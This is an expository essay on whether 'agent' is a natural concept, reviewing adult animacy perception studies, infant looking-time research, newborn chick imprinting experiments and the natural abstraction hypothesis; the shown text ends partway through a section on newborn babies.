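# Inborn agency detection in infants and animals, and whether "agent" is a natural concept

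## The question: is "agent" a concept any good predictor would form?

An agent is something that acts to bring about particular outcomes, so knowing its goals helps an observer predict what it will do. A cat stalking a bird is an agent, unlike a stone rolling downhill. Infants in their first year treat things that move by themselves differently from things that need a push, and newly hatched chicks and several other animals respond early to signs that something moves itself or pursues a goal. Psychologists have studied how people pick out agents since at least 1944, when two of them showed adults a film of moving triangles. Researchers have since extended the work to babies, animals and artificial neural networks.

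There are two competing explanations for why the concept of an agent exists. The first is that "agent" marks a regularity in the world that any good predictor would find. A predictor here is any system, living or artificial, that learns to anticipate what it will observe next. The second explanation is that the concept is a contingent prior, an expectation people hold before seeing the relevant evidence because their ancestors' survival depended on dealing with predators, prey, parents and rivals.

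A cat chasing a mouse round a kitchen shows the appeal of the first answer. The cat turns when the mouse turns, and if somebody shuts a door, it goes round by the hall. Predicting this from the cat's muscles would take an enormous amount of information, and the observer would have to start again at every turn. An observer who knows that the cat is after the mouse needs only that fact, which stays useful when the route changes. On the contingent answer, this works, but other concepts might work as well. A predictor with a different history could have separate expectations for cats, people and cars, and no general idea of a thing with a goal.

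A middle position is that evolution supplies crude detectors for simple visible features (animacy cues, such as starting from rest), which direct a young learner's attention to things that really do have goals, and the learner works out the rest. *Animal Agency* (Steward 2009), a philosophical paper that reviews the infant evidence, describes a similar model by the psychologists Biro and Leslie (2007). In their model, the infant starts with a few triggers: motion that begins without a push, arrival at the same end by different routes, and an action that produces a visible effect. It then learns which other features go along with the triggers, such as the general look of the things that show them. Eventually it can recognise an action without any trigger, as when somebody playing musical statues deliberately stands still, and it can reject things that set off the triggers misleadingly. However,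 Biro and Leslie also give the infant a core notion of a goal-directed agent for the triggers to activate. A leaner version would have the infant learn that notion from experience, and whether this is possible is the point in dispute.

If the regularity alone is enough to produce the concept, distantly related animals and artificial networks should arrive at something like "agent" after enough experience, without special preparation. If the concept is contingent, some good predictors should do without it. If evolution supplies only detectors for certain cues, very young animals should respond to those cues even when there is no goal behind them.

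### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more exact form of the claim that any good predictor would form the concept. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), explains it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Most of the detail in any small part of the world never affects the parts far away, because noise wipes it out in between. The information that does matter at a distance is a small fraction of what a full description of the system would contain. For example, a water bottle contains something like a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. The hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind settle on roughly the same summaries, and that these are mostly the concepts people already use.

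In symbols, let X be the system in full detail, Y something far away, and f(X) a summary of X. The summary is a good one when

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

which means that once an observer knows f(X), the remaining detail in X adds almost nothing to a prediction about Y. For the kitchen, X would be the whole state of the cat's body, Y its whereabouts a minute later, and f(X) something like "it is after that mouse", together with its present position.

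Wentworth has theorems about part of this. One, the telephone theorem, implies that in worlds where things interact directly only with their neighbours, only information conserved almost perfectly at each step can matter over long distances. That result is about the world, and when the interviewer asked which minds converge on the summaries, and how many, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet cover this. The convergence of minds matters most for "agent", and it remains an empirical conjecture.

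Wentworth believes that "agent" is such a summary. He told AXRP that it lies "squarely on the clean side of things", closer to mathematical concepts like information than to "water bottle". His own starting point was the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by a simple rule. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and heads off in a random direction. Biologists find it helpful to describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are systems of equations with no goals in them, and nobody has a general method for deriving the goal from the equations.

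*Agency is not a natural kind*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agency is only a lens, though one of the most predictively useful concepts people have. On this view, a tangle of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb lies behind a person's behaviour, and no clear boundary separates agents from other things. One commenter replied that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that moves about, senses and manipulates things. The two may disagree less than it appears. A natural kind, in the essay's sense, needs a clear boundary or a clear underlying property, whereas a natural abstraction can have vague edges as long as many learners find the same summary useful. People widely agree about what counts as an agent, a puzzle Wentworth raises in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, and this agreement is some evidence that agency is a natural abstraction.

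Alignment researchers care about the answer because a network that shared people's concepts would be easier to interpret and instruct. If the hypothesis holds, Wentworth expects that someone with the right mathematics could find those concepts inside a neural network. If "agent" is a contingent concept, a network might predict human behaviour very well without containing anything that corresponds to a person's goals.

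### Animacy, self-propelled motion, goals and beliefs

Much of the literature uses "agency detection" for four different abilities. Detecting animacy means noticing that a thing is, or looks, alive and self-moving. Detecting self-propelled motion means noticing only that a movement began or changed with no visible outside push. Attributing a goal means expecting a thing to keep pursuing the same outcome when its circumstances change. Attributing a belief means expecting a thing to act on its view of the world, even when that view is wrong.

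Self-propulsion, life and goals do not always occur together. A balloon on a light draught seems to propel itself but has no goal, a sleeping dog looks alive but is not moving, and a homing missile holds to its target but is not alive. To predict that a man will search an empty drawer for his keys, an observer has to assume both that he wants the keys and that he wrongly believes they are in the drawer.

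In *A Theory of Agency*, the developmental psychologist Leslie builds on separations of this kind. He uses "Agent" for a lasting type of object, not for whatever happens to cause an event. A stone that breaks a window is a cause but not an Agent, while a person who gets knocked over is still an Agent. He also distinguishes Agents from living things, because growth and reproduction are not part of his core notion of an Agent. Agents differ from other objects in three ways, and Leslie proposes a separate mental mechanism to track each.

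At the mechanical level, an Agent has its own internal and renewable source of what Leslie calls FORCE, an intuitive notion that he distinguishes from the physicist's. Ordinary objects have FORCE only when something else has passed it to them by contact. Leslie uses this distinction to explain why infants appear to treat a hand as moving a toy when the two move off together, even though their matching motions alone don't show which is moving the other. On his account, infants have seen hands move unaided, have concluded that hands contain a source of FORCE, and so assign the active role to the hand.

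The actional level concerns goals and perception. Contact no longer matters, because a goal is a state that has not yet come about and may never do so, and a perceived object may be across the room. Leslie says this ability begins in roughly the second half of the first year, when infants start to refuse food, follow another person's gaze, and ask for things by reaching towards them and looking at their mother.

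The cognitive level concerns an Agent's attitude to information. For example, John jumps into a shop doorway because he wrongly thinks it is raining. Leslie points out that the nonexistent rain can explain why John jumped, but never why he was wet. Leslie takes pretend play, which appears in the second half of the second year, to be the first clear sign that children understand such attitudes.

Three of the four abilities therefore correspond to Leslie's levels (self-propelled motion to the mechanical, goals to the actional, beliefs to the cognitive), while animacy corresponds to none. His evidence that the levels are distinct comes partly from the order in which they appear and partly from autism, in which he reports a specific impairment at the cognitive level and a relative sparing of the actional one. He also judged the evidence that great apes understand goals to be reasonably good,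 and the evidence that they understand beliefs to be much weaker. This doesn't settle whether the mechanisms are separate. If a single ability covered both goals and beliefs, and beliefs were harder to understand, development and autism would show the same patterns. The distinctions between the abilities still hold even if Leslie is wrong about the mechanisms. They matter for the main question because it could easily be that every good predictor forms a concept of self-propelled motion but not every one forms a concept of belief.

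They also limit what any one experiment can establish. Steward describes a study in which Spelke, Phillips and Woodward (1995) showed seven-month-olds one object stopping short of another, which then moved. The infants looked longer at this than at a version in which the objects touched, as if they expected objects to act on one another only by contact. When people replaced the objects, the difference disappeared. The result shows that infants of this age do not apply the contact rule to people, but not that they credit people with goals, since they may know only that people can move without a push.

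### What "inborn" means

"Inborn" can mean at least three things: that a trait is present at birth, that the animal did not learn it, or that every member of the species has it. Each can hold without the others. Newborns recognise their mother's voice, which they have heard in the womb, so a trait can be present at birth and still be learned. Puberty is unlearned but begins years after birth. Everyone comes to expect that a dropped cup will fall, but that is no reason to think the expectation is unlearned, since everyone has probably met the same evidence.

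The philosopher Paul Griffiths (2002) found a related confusion in biology, where people use "innate" without distinguishing whether a trait develops the same way across many environments, is universal in a species, or is an evolutionary adaptation. He concluded that scientists should drop the word. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, keeps it and follows Ritchie (2021) in taking "innate" to mean "unlearned", arguing that the long dispute about the mind has always been about this. On this definition, universality, early appearance and a plausible evolutionary purpose are evidence that a trait is innate, rather than part of the word's meaning. Carruthers adds that innate traits can change. Bitter tastes, for example, are innately unpleasant, but people learn to enjoy them.

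"Unlearned" is also the sense that separates the rival answers about agents, but it is hard to test in people. It is easier to test in precocial animals, which can see and walk very soon after birth or hatching. An experimenter can hatch a chick in the dark and keep it there until the test, so that the test display is almost the first thing it sees. If the chick then walks towards one moving shape rather than another, it cannot have learned the preference by watching things move. It could still have learned from touch and sound inside the egg, though it is hard to see how these could produce a preference among visible motions.

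Researchers may not raise babies in the dark to control what they see before a test. Newborns also see poorly and cannot walk towards what interests them, so most studies of goal attribution use infants several months old. By six months, an infant has spent well over a thousand waking hours among people. Success at that age shows that an expectation comes early, which fits equally well with an unlearned concept and one learned quickly from abundant evidence. Experiments on chicks avoid this problem because chicks can be raised in the dark, but their results don't directly show what human infants are born with.

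### How looking time reveals what infants expect

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists use the looking-time method, which measures how long they look at events. In the first stage, habituation, the experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until its looks grow short. The infant then sees one or more test events that differ from the original in a chosen way. If its looks grow longer again, it has noticed the change. If it looks longer at one test event than at another, the researcher infers that the longer-watched event violated an expectation.

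Leslie gives a good example from his work with Keeble (1987) on six-month-olds. One group watched a film in which a moving object hit a stationary one, which set off at once. To adults this looks like a push. The other group watched the same film with a short delay before the second object moved, which destroys the impression of pushing. After habituation, each group saw its own film run backwards. The reversal changed the direction of motion and the order of events equally for both groups, but it swapped the pusher and the pushed only in the film without the delay. Infants who had watched that film recovered their attention more, so they had apparently registered which object did the pushing.

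The reversal is clever because it deals with the method's main weakness, which is that infants look longer for many reasons. An event may be new to them or have more going on in it, and sometimes they prefer what they already know. Longer looking shows that infants can tell two events apart, but it is evidence that a broken expectation held their attention only if the experimenter has removed the other differences between the events.

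In a second study, by Leslie and Das Gupta, six-month-olds watched an upturned cup slide an object along a table and lift to reveal it in its new place. Later, the cup lifted to reveal nothing. The infants might have looked longer at the empty table only because a familiar part of the display was missing, so the experimenters added an event with the same cup movements but no object at any stage, from which even more was missing. The infants looked longer when the object vanished than when there had never been one. They did so again when the experimenters left out the earlier training in which the object reappeared.

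Even carefully controlled experiments can be disputed. Cohen and Oakes, using different displays, found signs that ten-month-olds perceive a push as a cause, but found no such signs in six-month-olds. Leslie replied that the infants in their study who picked up the spatial and temporal details of the displays also picked up the causal ones, so the younger infants may have had difficulty seeing the particular objects. The looking times are consistent with both interpretations. Such results also usually come from small groups of babies, and some of the best-known ones have been hard to replicate.

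## Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes

Adults, unlike infants, can describe what they see. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made use of this by showing 114 undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the figures out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and filmed their image in a mirror underneath, moving them slightly between exposures.

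The large triangle goes into the rectangle, which the researchers call the house, and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc arrive. The large triangle comes out and fights the small one while the disc slips inside. The large triangle follows the disc in and chases it until the small triangle opens the door. The disc gets out, and the pair shut the large triangle in. It eventually escapes, chases them twice round the house and, once they have gone, breaks down the walls. This summary uses words for people, such as "fights" and "chases". Heider and Simmel also used such words, explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and too difficult to understand.

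Heider and Simmel gave only one group, of 34 women, a neutral instruction, to write down what happened in the picture. Thirty-three of them described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman kept almost entirely to geometry, though by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked them ten questions, such as why the two triangles fought. A third group, of 44, had similar instructions but saw the film backwards. All 36 women in the second group and 42 of the 44 in the third described human actions, but because they had been told to, these figures are weak evidence about what people do unprompted.

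Heider and Simmel's evidence for a spontaneous response came from 34 students and a single film. Ratajska and colleagues revisited the finding 75 years later in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, with 32 new coloured videos and 66 viewers. Torabian and Grossman (2023), who review this research in *When shapes are more than shapes*, write that the new clips convey rich stories about matters other than conflict, though they last only 13 to 23 seconds.

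Of the 36 women who answered the ten questions in the 1944 study, 35 called the large triangle something like aggressive, bullying or bad-tempered, and 33 thought that the disc went into the house for protection. They disagreed more about the relationships behind the fight. Half described two men fighting over a woman, 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother whose two children had come home late. People seem to pick out the hitting and chasing in much the same way and then supply their own stories.

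When a triangle and the door move together in the film, their contact doesn't show which is moving the other. Yet every viewer saw the triangle moving the door, whether the film ran forward or backward. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the fact that the triangle moves by itself elsewhere in the film and the door never does. Leslie later explained infants' reactions to a hand and a toy in the same way.

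A chase is ambiguous too, since the shape in front could be fleeing or leading. When the film ran forwards, almost everyone who mentioned the last pursuit saw the large triangle chasing the other two. When it ran backwards, the pair moved behind the large triangle, and only nine viewers clearly said whether it was being chased or leading. Four thought the pair were chasing it, and five thought it was leading them. Their interpretations fitted the characters they had given the shapes. One viewer who thought the large triangle was leading took it for a stubborn landlord showing the others a house to rent.

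Heider and Simmel thought that seeing movements as actions had a practical advantage. The changing views from a train window make sense once the passenger relates them to objects that stay put. Similarly, they suggested, a series of movements makes sense once the viewer finds a lasting motive behind it. This is close to the idea that "agent" is a useful summary of the world. In *Good intentions*, Nguyen and van Buren (2025) make the link to prediction explicit, suggesting that it is simpler to predict that a moving dart will keep turning to face another shape than to extrapolate its motion. However, Heider and Simmel never stopped the film to ask what would happen next. Their viewers were explaining movements they had already seen, and a story that connects past events does not necessarily help predict the next one.

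### Which movements look alive

The film contains too many movements to show which ones create the impression of life. Stewart (1982) proposed that an object looks alive when its motion would need a hidden source of energy, as when it speeds up with nothing pushing it. She showed people a ball moving among stationary bars. The ball consistently looked alive only when it started from rest, turned to avoid a collision, or headed straight for a goal. Viewers disagreed about many other movements that should have looked alive according to her proposal.

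Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) simplified the display further, to a single white shape crossing a dark screen. It moved steadily for 375 milliseconds, then changed speed and direction at the same instant and moved for another 375. This was enough to make it look alive, and the impression grew with the size of the turn and with the final speed. A rectangle that turned to point along its new path looked more alive than a dot. A rectangle that kept its old orientation did not look alive to most viewers, though it followed the same path as the dot and gained the same energy, so a hidden energy source cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the unturned rectangle looked lifeless because animals generally face the way they are going.

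Surroundings change the impression too. If a stationary rectangle stands exactly where the dot changes course, viewers tend not to see the change as intentional, even when a real collision would send the dot along a different path. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that the surroundings could make a shape look more or less alive, and that shapes looked more alive when they seemed to have intentions. They concluded that seeing a thing as alive may require attributing some minimal mental capacity to it.

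Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, goes further and argues that to look animate is to look like an agent. Westfall points out that plants are alive but rarely look animate, whereas a robot can look animate without being alive. Swarms of insects are a difficult case for this view, because they look alive even when nobody can tell what any insect is trying to do. If Westfall is right, animacy and agency are different concepts, but the visual system may not distinguish them.

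Researchers can vary a chase precisely because the pursuer's path depends on what the other shape does. Dittrich and Lea filled a screen with randomly moving letters and programmed one of them, the "wolf", to stalk another, the "sheep". Viewers saw more purpose in the wolf when it was programmed to head more directly for the sheep. The impression weakened, but did not disappear, when the sheep was invisible.

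A wolf moving at speed v, at an angle θ to the line between it and a stationary sheep, closes the distance at a rate of v cos θ. Even at 60 degrees off course, it approaches at half its full speed. A wolf that weaves can therefore be quite effective and still look less purposeful than one that runs straight. Viewers appear to respond to how direct the pursuit looks as well as to whether the wolf is gaining on the sheep.

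### Do people see animacy or infer it?

Researchers disagree about whether viewers literally see a shape as alive or only judge that it is. In a familiar illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, which suggests that the error arises in vision. By contrast, someone who judges from a pile of post that a neighbour is away will drop the idea on hearing the neighbour cough. Heider and Simmel called their subject "perception", but they used the word for every cognitive process that follows stimulation of the senses, so they were not taking a side.

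The impression of life resembles a visual illusion in some ways. It persists in people who know they are looking at cardboard, and it depends on fine details, such as whether a rectangle turns to face its new path. Dittrich and Lea found that changing viewers' instructions made very little difference, while almost every change to the motion had some effect.

Better evidence comes from tasks in which people would do best to ignore which way the shapes point. Westfall describes experiments by Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010), in which people steered a cursor among arrowheads that moved at random. The arrowheads seemed to be chasing the cursor when they always pointed at it, but not when they pointed at right angles to it. The researchers then added a red shape that really was chasing the cursor and asked people to avoid both it and the arrowheads. People did best when the arrowheads pointed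 at right angles to the cursor, worse when they pointed at the red pursuer, and worst when they pointed at the cursor itself. In a similar experiment by van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, people collected dots of "food" with a cursor and did worse when nearby darts turned to face it. These results are hard to explain as considered judgements, since the directions of the arrowheads and darts were irrelevant to the tasks.

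Westfall also appeals to speed. People can turn their eyes towards a photograph containing an animal in about 120 milliseconds, whereas in a separate study they took 160 to 200 milliseconds to turn towards a diamond of a particular colour. However, people could use fur, faces and outlines in the still photographs, so this result has little bearing on moving triangles.

Sceptics can accept all these results and still deny that anyone sees animacy. They hold that people see only shapes and movements, and that certain patterns quickly trigger the thought that one thing is chasing another. Westfall separates the question of whether the response is visual from the question of whether it is a response to agency or only to patterns. Westfall favours agency because the response draws attention to just those things whose behaviour people can best explain by beliefs and desires. This argument is reasonable,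 but a detector for a crude pattern would draw attention to mostly the same things if the pattern usually came from animals.

Evidence suggests that judgement also plays a part. Stewart's viewers often disagreed about the same movement, which they should not have done if the response were entirely automatic. Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman (1995) found that people tended to see a ball as alive when its movements made sense in relation to an obstacle or a goal, and as lifeless when the setting was odd or absent. The researchers concluded that people draw on knowledge about causes as well as on motion. One possible reply is that the visual system itself takes account of obstacles.

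Torabian and Grossman report a similar disagreement about how people recognise that two shapes are interacting. Rasmussen and Jiang found that people's ratings of interaction differed when the same animation ran forwards and backwards, and they argued that viewers reason about the story as well as responding to the motion. But running a film backwards turns speeding up into slowing down, so the two versions do not contain the same simple cues. Shu and colleagues used shapes whose movements came from aerial videos of real people, and built a computer model that accurately predicted people's judgements even though it did not explicitly represent goals or intentions.

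Experiments in which people search for a chase give clearer evidence that perceiving one is not fully automatic. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports that how accurately and quickly people found a chase depended on how many other objects were on the screen. This suggests that they had to check the objects one after another, whereas a single red dot among green ones stands out however many green ones there are.

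In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in which vision uses simple features to search the whole scene at once for movements that look goal-directed. A slower process then selects some of the candidates and infers their intentions, within the limits of attention and memory. In *Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the Heider and Simmel display as engaging both perception and cognition. A division like this would explain why some effects of animacy are so hard to suppress while finding a chase in a crowd takes effort. It would also fit the 1944 answers, where people agreed about the fight and the chase but not about the love affair.

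Settling this dispute would not show whether the response is inborn, because long practice can make a learned response fast, automatic and hard to resist. Reading is learned, for example, yet a literate adult cannot look at a short, familiar word without reading it.

### Who responds differently

A few people do not respond to the film in the usual way. Heberlein and colleagues showed it to a patient with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotion. The patient, unlike healthy viewers and people with damage elsewhere in the brain, described the shapes without any social or human terms. Klin (2000) and Rutherford, Pennington and Rogers (2006) found that autistic people can also respond differently.

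The patient's case suggests that the usual description depends on particular parts of the brain. It does not show that evolution prepared those parts for detecting agents, since brain damage can also destroy the ability to read, which is learned. The evidence from autism is hard to interpret because autistic children often have different social experiences from early in life, so a difference in their responses could also be learned. Descriptions in words are also an indirect measure, because somebody might see a chase without thinking to describe it as one.

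Three- and four-year-olds already attribute desires, emotions and personalities to the shapes. Torabian and Grossman quote a three-year-old girl from a study by Berry and Springer, who explained that "The daddy is chasing the little one around the house" and that he got mad when he failed. Rochat and colleagues found that even three-month-olds preferred watching two discs in a chase to watching two discs that moved independently. The infants could tell the displays apart, though they may have liked the coordination between the discs without seeing a pursuit. A three-year-old could have learned about chases from games and stories, but a three-month-old is less likely to have done so, and newborns, who have also been tested in experiments, have had even less time to learn.

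Comparisons between societies have mostly found that people see moving shapes in similar ways. Blythe and colleagues had devised a way to predict which of six intentions people will see from seven cues in the shapes' motion. Barrett, Todd, Miller and Blythe (2005) then compared how people in different societies recognise intentions such as chasing, courting and fighting from motion alone. Other psychologists have cited their findings as evidence that this ability may be universal. Morris and Peng found that American and Chinese viewers also saw simple pushes in the same way, although the two groups explain people's behaviour very differently. This suggests that culture influences how people explain a display more than what they see in it.

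### What agreement among adults can show

Agreement across societies is evidence against the idea that the response depends on something peculiar to one culture, such as cartoons. It does not show that the response is inborn, just as universal agreement that a dropped cup will fall does not show that this expectation is inborn. Animals everywhere start moving without a push, face the way they are going and turn when their prey turns, so people everywhere could have learned the same things from watching them.

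The film is also poor evidence that people see agents where there are none. Heider and Simmel planned each scene and moved the cardboard shapes accordingly, so a viewer who sees the large triangle chase the disc has correctly understood what they meant, as an audience does at a puppet show. Seeing pursuit in Dittrich and Lea's wolf is not much of a mistake either. The program made the wolf head for the sheep wherever the sheep went, so anyone who assumed it was after the sheep would have predicted its path well.

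In the experiments with the randomly moving arrowheads, however, people were mistaken when they saw pursuit. The arrowheads kept turning to point at the cursor but moved independently of it, so anyone who expected them to close in would have predicted badly. A cue can therefore produce an impression of pursuit when nothing is pursuing, as one would expect if evolution had supplied crude detectors. But experience could have built the same detector, because in ordinary life a thing that keeps turning to face somebody usually is interested in them.

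## Newly hatched chicks and newborn babies

The best evidence that agency detection is partly inborn comes from how chicks hatched in the dark first react to moving objects. Unlike adult humans, they have had no chance to learn that things which start, turn and chase by themselves are usually alive.

In a typical experiment, researchers incubate fertilised eggs in darkness for three weeks and let the chicks hatch in darkness too. Within hours a chick is eager to find a mother. The experimenter puts it in the middle of a runway with a screen at each end, in a room with no other light. Each screen shows a different moving display. For six minutes or more, the experimenter records how long the chick stays near each one, then works out a preference score:

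score = 100 × (time near display A) / (time near A + time near B).

A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick went only to display A. Each chick takes the test once, because afterwards it is no longer inexperienced.

Chicks approach the screens because they are ready for filial imprinting. The review *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* defines this as the process that limits a young animal's social behaviour to a particular object or class of objects. In a farmyard the object is normally the mother hen, but in a laboratory it can be a coloured box. Chicks imprint more easily on moving objects than on stationary ones, and the experiments test whether some kinds of movement are more effective than others.

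### Self-propelled objects and pushed ones

*Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) reported that visually inexperienced chicks prefer an object that moves by itself to one that a collision sets moving. Mascalzoni's doctoral thesis, *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy*, describes four such experiments in detail, with 437 chicks in all.

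Each chick first watched a looping film of two ovals, one red and one purple, for about 90 minutes. In the main version, oval A started from rest, moved until it touched oval B, and stopped. B immediately moved the same distance in the same direction at the same speed. Adults see A push B, as they do in the film Leslie and Keeble showed to infants. Mascalzoni then gave the chick a choice between A and B in the runway. She showed other groups altered films to find out what the chicks were responding to.

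| Film | What adults see | Chicks | Time near the oval that moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A touches B, which sets off at once | A moves itself and pushes B | 102 | 60.7% |
| B moves first, then A, with no contact | Both move themselves | 137 | 45.0% |
| A touches B, which sets off three seconds later | Both move themselves | 123 | 51.0% |
| A pushes B, but screens hide A's start and B's stop | A pushes B, but nobody sees how A began to move | 75 | 45.8% |

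Only the 60.7% differed reliably from 50%. If chicks liked whichever oval moved first, they would have favoured B in the film with no contact. If they liked the oval that touched the other, they would have favoured A in the film with the pause. When screens kept them from seeing the pusher start unaided, they had no preference, which suggests that they were not drawn to the pusher as such.

Mascalzoni also checked that the chicks were not just reacting to how the ovals moved during the test. For some chicks, the ovals moved back and forth, which might have made both look self-propelled. For others, each oval emerged from behind one partition and disappeared behind another, so its source of motion was unclear. Both groups scored similarly, so the chicks had apparently formed their preference while watching the film.

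The preference was modest. If a chick spent the whole six minutes near the screens, a score of 60.7 would mean about 3 minutes 40 seconds near A and 2 minutes 20 seconds near B. Mascalzoni also excluded 189 of the 626 chicks she tested because they never left the middle of the runway. The remaining chicks had an hour and a half of visual experience before the test, which they must have used to learn which colour went with which role. But nothing in the film rewarded them for choosing the self-propelled oval, so the preference for that role seems unlearned.

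### Changes of speed, body alignment and upward movement

A change in speed can also show that a moving object is moving itself. *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 experiment in which Rosa-Salva, Grassi and others gave chicks a choice between two red balls. Both balls were already moving when they appeared. One crossed the screen at a constant speed, while the other suddenly sped up a third of the way across and returned to its original speed after another third. Chicks preferred the ball that changed speed. The review *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reports two later replications.

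The preference vanished when a screen hid the moments at which the ball changed speed. Vallortigara concludes in *Born Knowing* that the chick has to see the change happen, since seeing two different speeds is not enough. A simple detector for visible acceleration would produce this result. However, a chick that cared about causes might behave the same way, because something behind the screen could have hit the ball.

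Chicks also respond to the direction in which an object points. Tremoulet and Feldman's adult viewers thought that a rectangle looked more alive when it turned to face along its path, and inexperienced chicks likewise prefer to approach objects that move along their longer axis. But Clara and colleagues (2009) found that chicks prefer to peck at small, insect-like shapes that move at right angles to their longer axis. Chicks peck at food and follow their mother, so they may well use different cues for the two purposes. In *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023) expected chicks to prefer objects that keep a stable orientation as they move, as animals do. The chicks showed no such preference, and they may have preferred objects whose orientation varied more.

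Upward motion is another cue, since a stone can fall unaided but cannot rise. In *A spontaneous gravity prior* (2023), Bliss, Vasas and colleagues showed 55 chicks a red circle accelerating upwards on one screen and an identical one accelerating downwards on another. The median chick spent 60.5% of its choice time near the rising circle. When the circles moved at a constant speed, the median for another 51 chicks was 63.2%. Chicks run away from objects that loom quickly, so they might only have been avoiding the falling circle. Bliss and colleagues therefore gave 31 chicks a choice between a falling circle and a blank screen, and all but one chose the circle. Another 48 chicks had no preference between a circle that rose at a constant speed and one that accelerated upwards, so the earlier preferences apparently depended on direction.

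### Biological motion

Vertebrates have a characteristic way of moving, which psychologists call biological motion. As a hen walks, her ankle stays a fixed distance from her knee, but its distance from her hip changes. Researchers call this movement semi-rigid because only some parts of the body stay a fixed distance apart. A viewer can recognise it from a few dots of light on the animal's joints, with the rest of the body invisible.

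Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, made such a display from a video of a walking hen, using 13 dots. They tested 765 chicks, with 95 to 100 in each comparison. The chicks preferred the walking hen to the same dots turning together like a solid object and to dots moving at random. They had no preference between the walking hen and a "scrambled" hen, in which each dot kept its own movement but was a centimetre out of place. They also had no preference between a walking hen and a walking cat, a potential predator.

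Chicks seem to be born with a preference for semi-rigid movement, which is much broader than an inborn picture of their mother, since the scrambled hen moved this way without looking like any real animal. If they had been born with a picture of their mother, they should have chosen the hen over the cat.

### Unpredictable timing

Animals also react to one another. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* (Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether chicks prefer animated discs that do the same. In a scene meant to resemble a hen with her brood, three small discs wandered about while a large one stood still. When the large disc moved off, the small ones waited a quarter of a second and then gathered round it. In the control animation, the discs moved at the same speeds and covered the same distances, but in a random order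 and in random directions. The researchers expected the chicks to prefer the family scene, but 35 of the 46 went first to the random one.

They then tested five more groups of 46 chicks each to find out why. With only the large discs visible, 24 chicks chose the disc from the family scene and 22 the one from the random scene. With only the small discs visible, the chicks split 23 to 23. The preference therefore depended on how the large and small discs moved in relation to each other. Chicks still preferred the random scene, by 31 to 15, after the researchers redrew the small discs as outlines so that the cluster would seem to grow less as the discs gathered. This ruled out fear of a growing cluster as the explanation.

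The other two groups saw a new animation, in which the small discs still moved a quarter of a second after the large one but went in random directions. Chicks showed no reliable preference between this and the family scene, with 28 choosing the new animation and 18 the family. When the alternative was the fully random scene, 30 chose the random scene and 16 the new animation. The small discs did not gather round the large one in either the new animation or the random scene, but the large disc's movements predicted when the small ones would move in the new animation and not in the random scene.

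The chicks therefore seem to keep track of how regularly one object's movements follow another's. Lemaire and colleagues suggest that the family scene looked mechanical because the small discs always reacted after the same delay, whereas animals' reaction times vary. Alternatively, the chicks may have quickly worked out the regular pattern and turned to the one they had not yet understood. Variable timing would be a cue to life if the first explanation is right, while the second would mean the chicks were showing a general curiosity that might be useful to any learner. The researchers proposed both explanations after their prediction had failed, and these experiments don't show which is right.

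A later study, *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024), found a weaker effect. It gave 240 chicks a choice between two hens walking towards each other and two walking apart, all shown as moving dots. The chicks' first choices were close to even. Over half an hour, females spent slightly more time near the hens that faced each other, while males had no preference. The researchers had reason to expect a sex difference, because male chicks are generally less interested in company.

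### Faces

Inexperienced chicks also respond to still objects. They prefer a stuffed hen to a cut-up, rearranged one. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) report that a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat attracts them as much as the hen, because the preference depends on the head and neck. Chicks also approach simple face-like drawings and pictures of human faces. According to *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, a comparison of chicks with human newborns, Japanese macaques with no experience of faces look equally at human and monkey faces, and longer at either than at objects.

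Human newborns look longer at three blobs arranged like eyes and a mouth than at the same pattern upside down. They could have learned this from the faces they see soon after birth. But Vallortigara reports that their brain response to the pattern, measured with scalp electrodes, weakens over the first hours of life, whereas learning should have strengthened it. The response could weaken for other reasons, such as tiredness, but the finding is hard to explain by quick learning alone.

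### Newborn babies and moving objects

Researchers can at best test human babies very young. Di Giorgio and colleagues tested the response to speed changes in babies 12 to 139 hours old, averaging 43 hours. Since newborns sleep for most of the day, a baby of average age might have been awake for about 14 hours, much of it near faces and hands. It had also felt its own limbs move in the womb.

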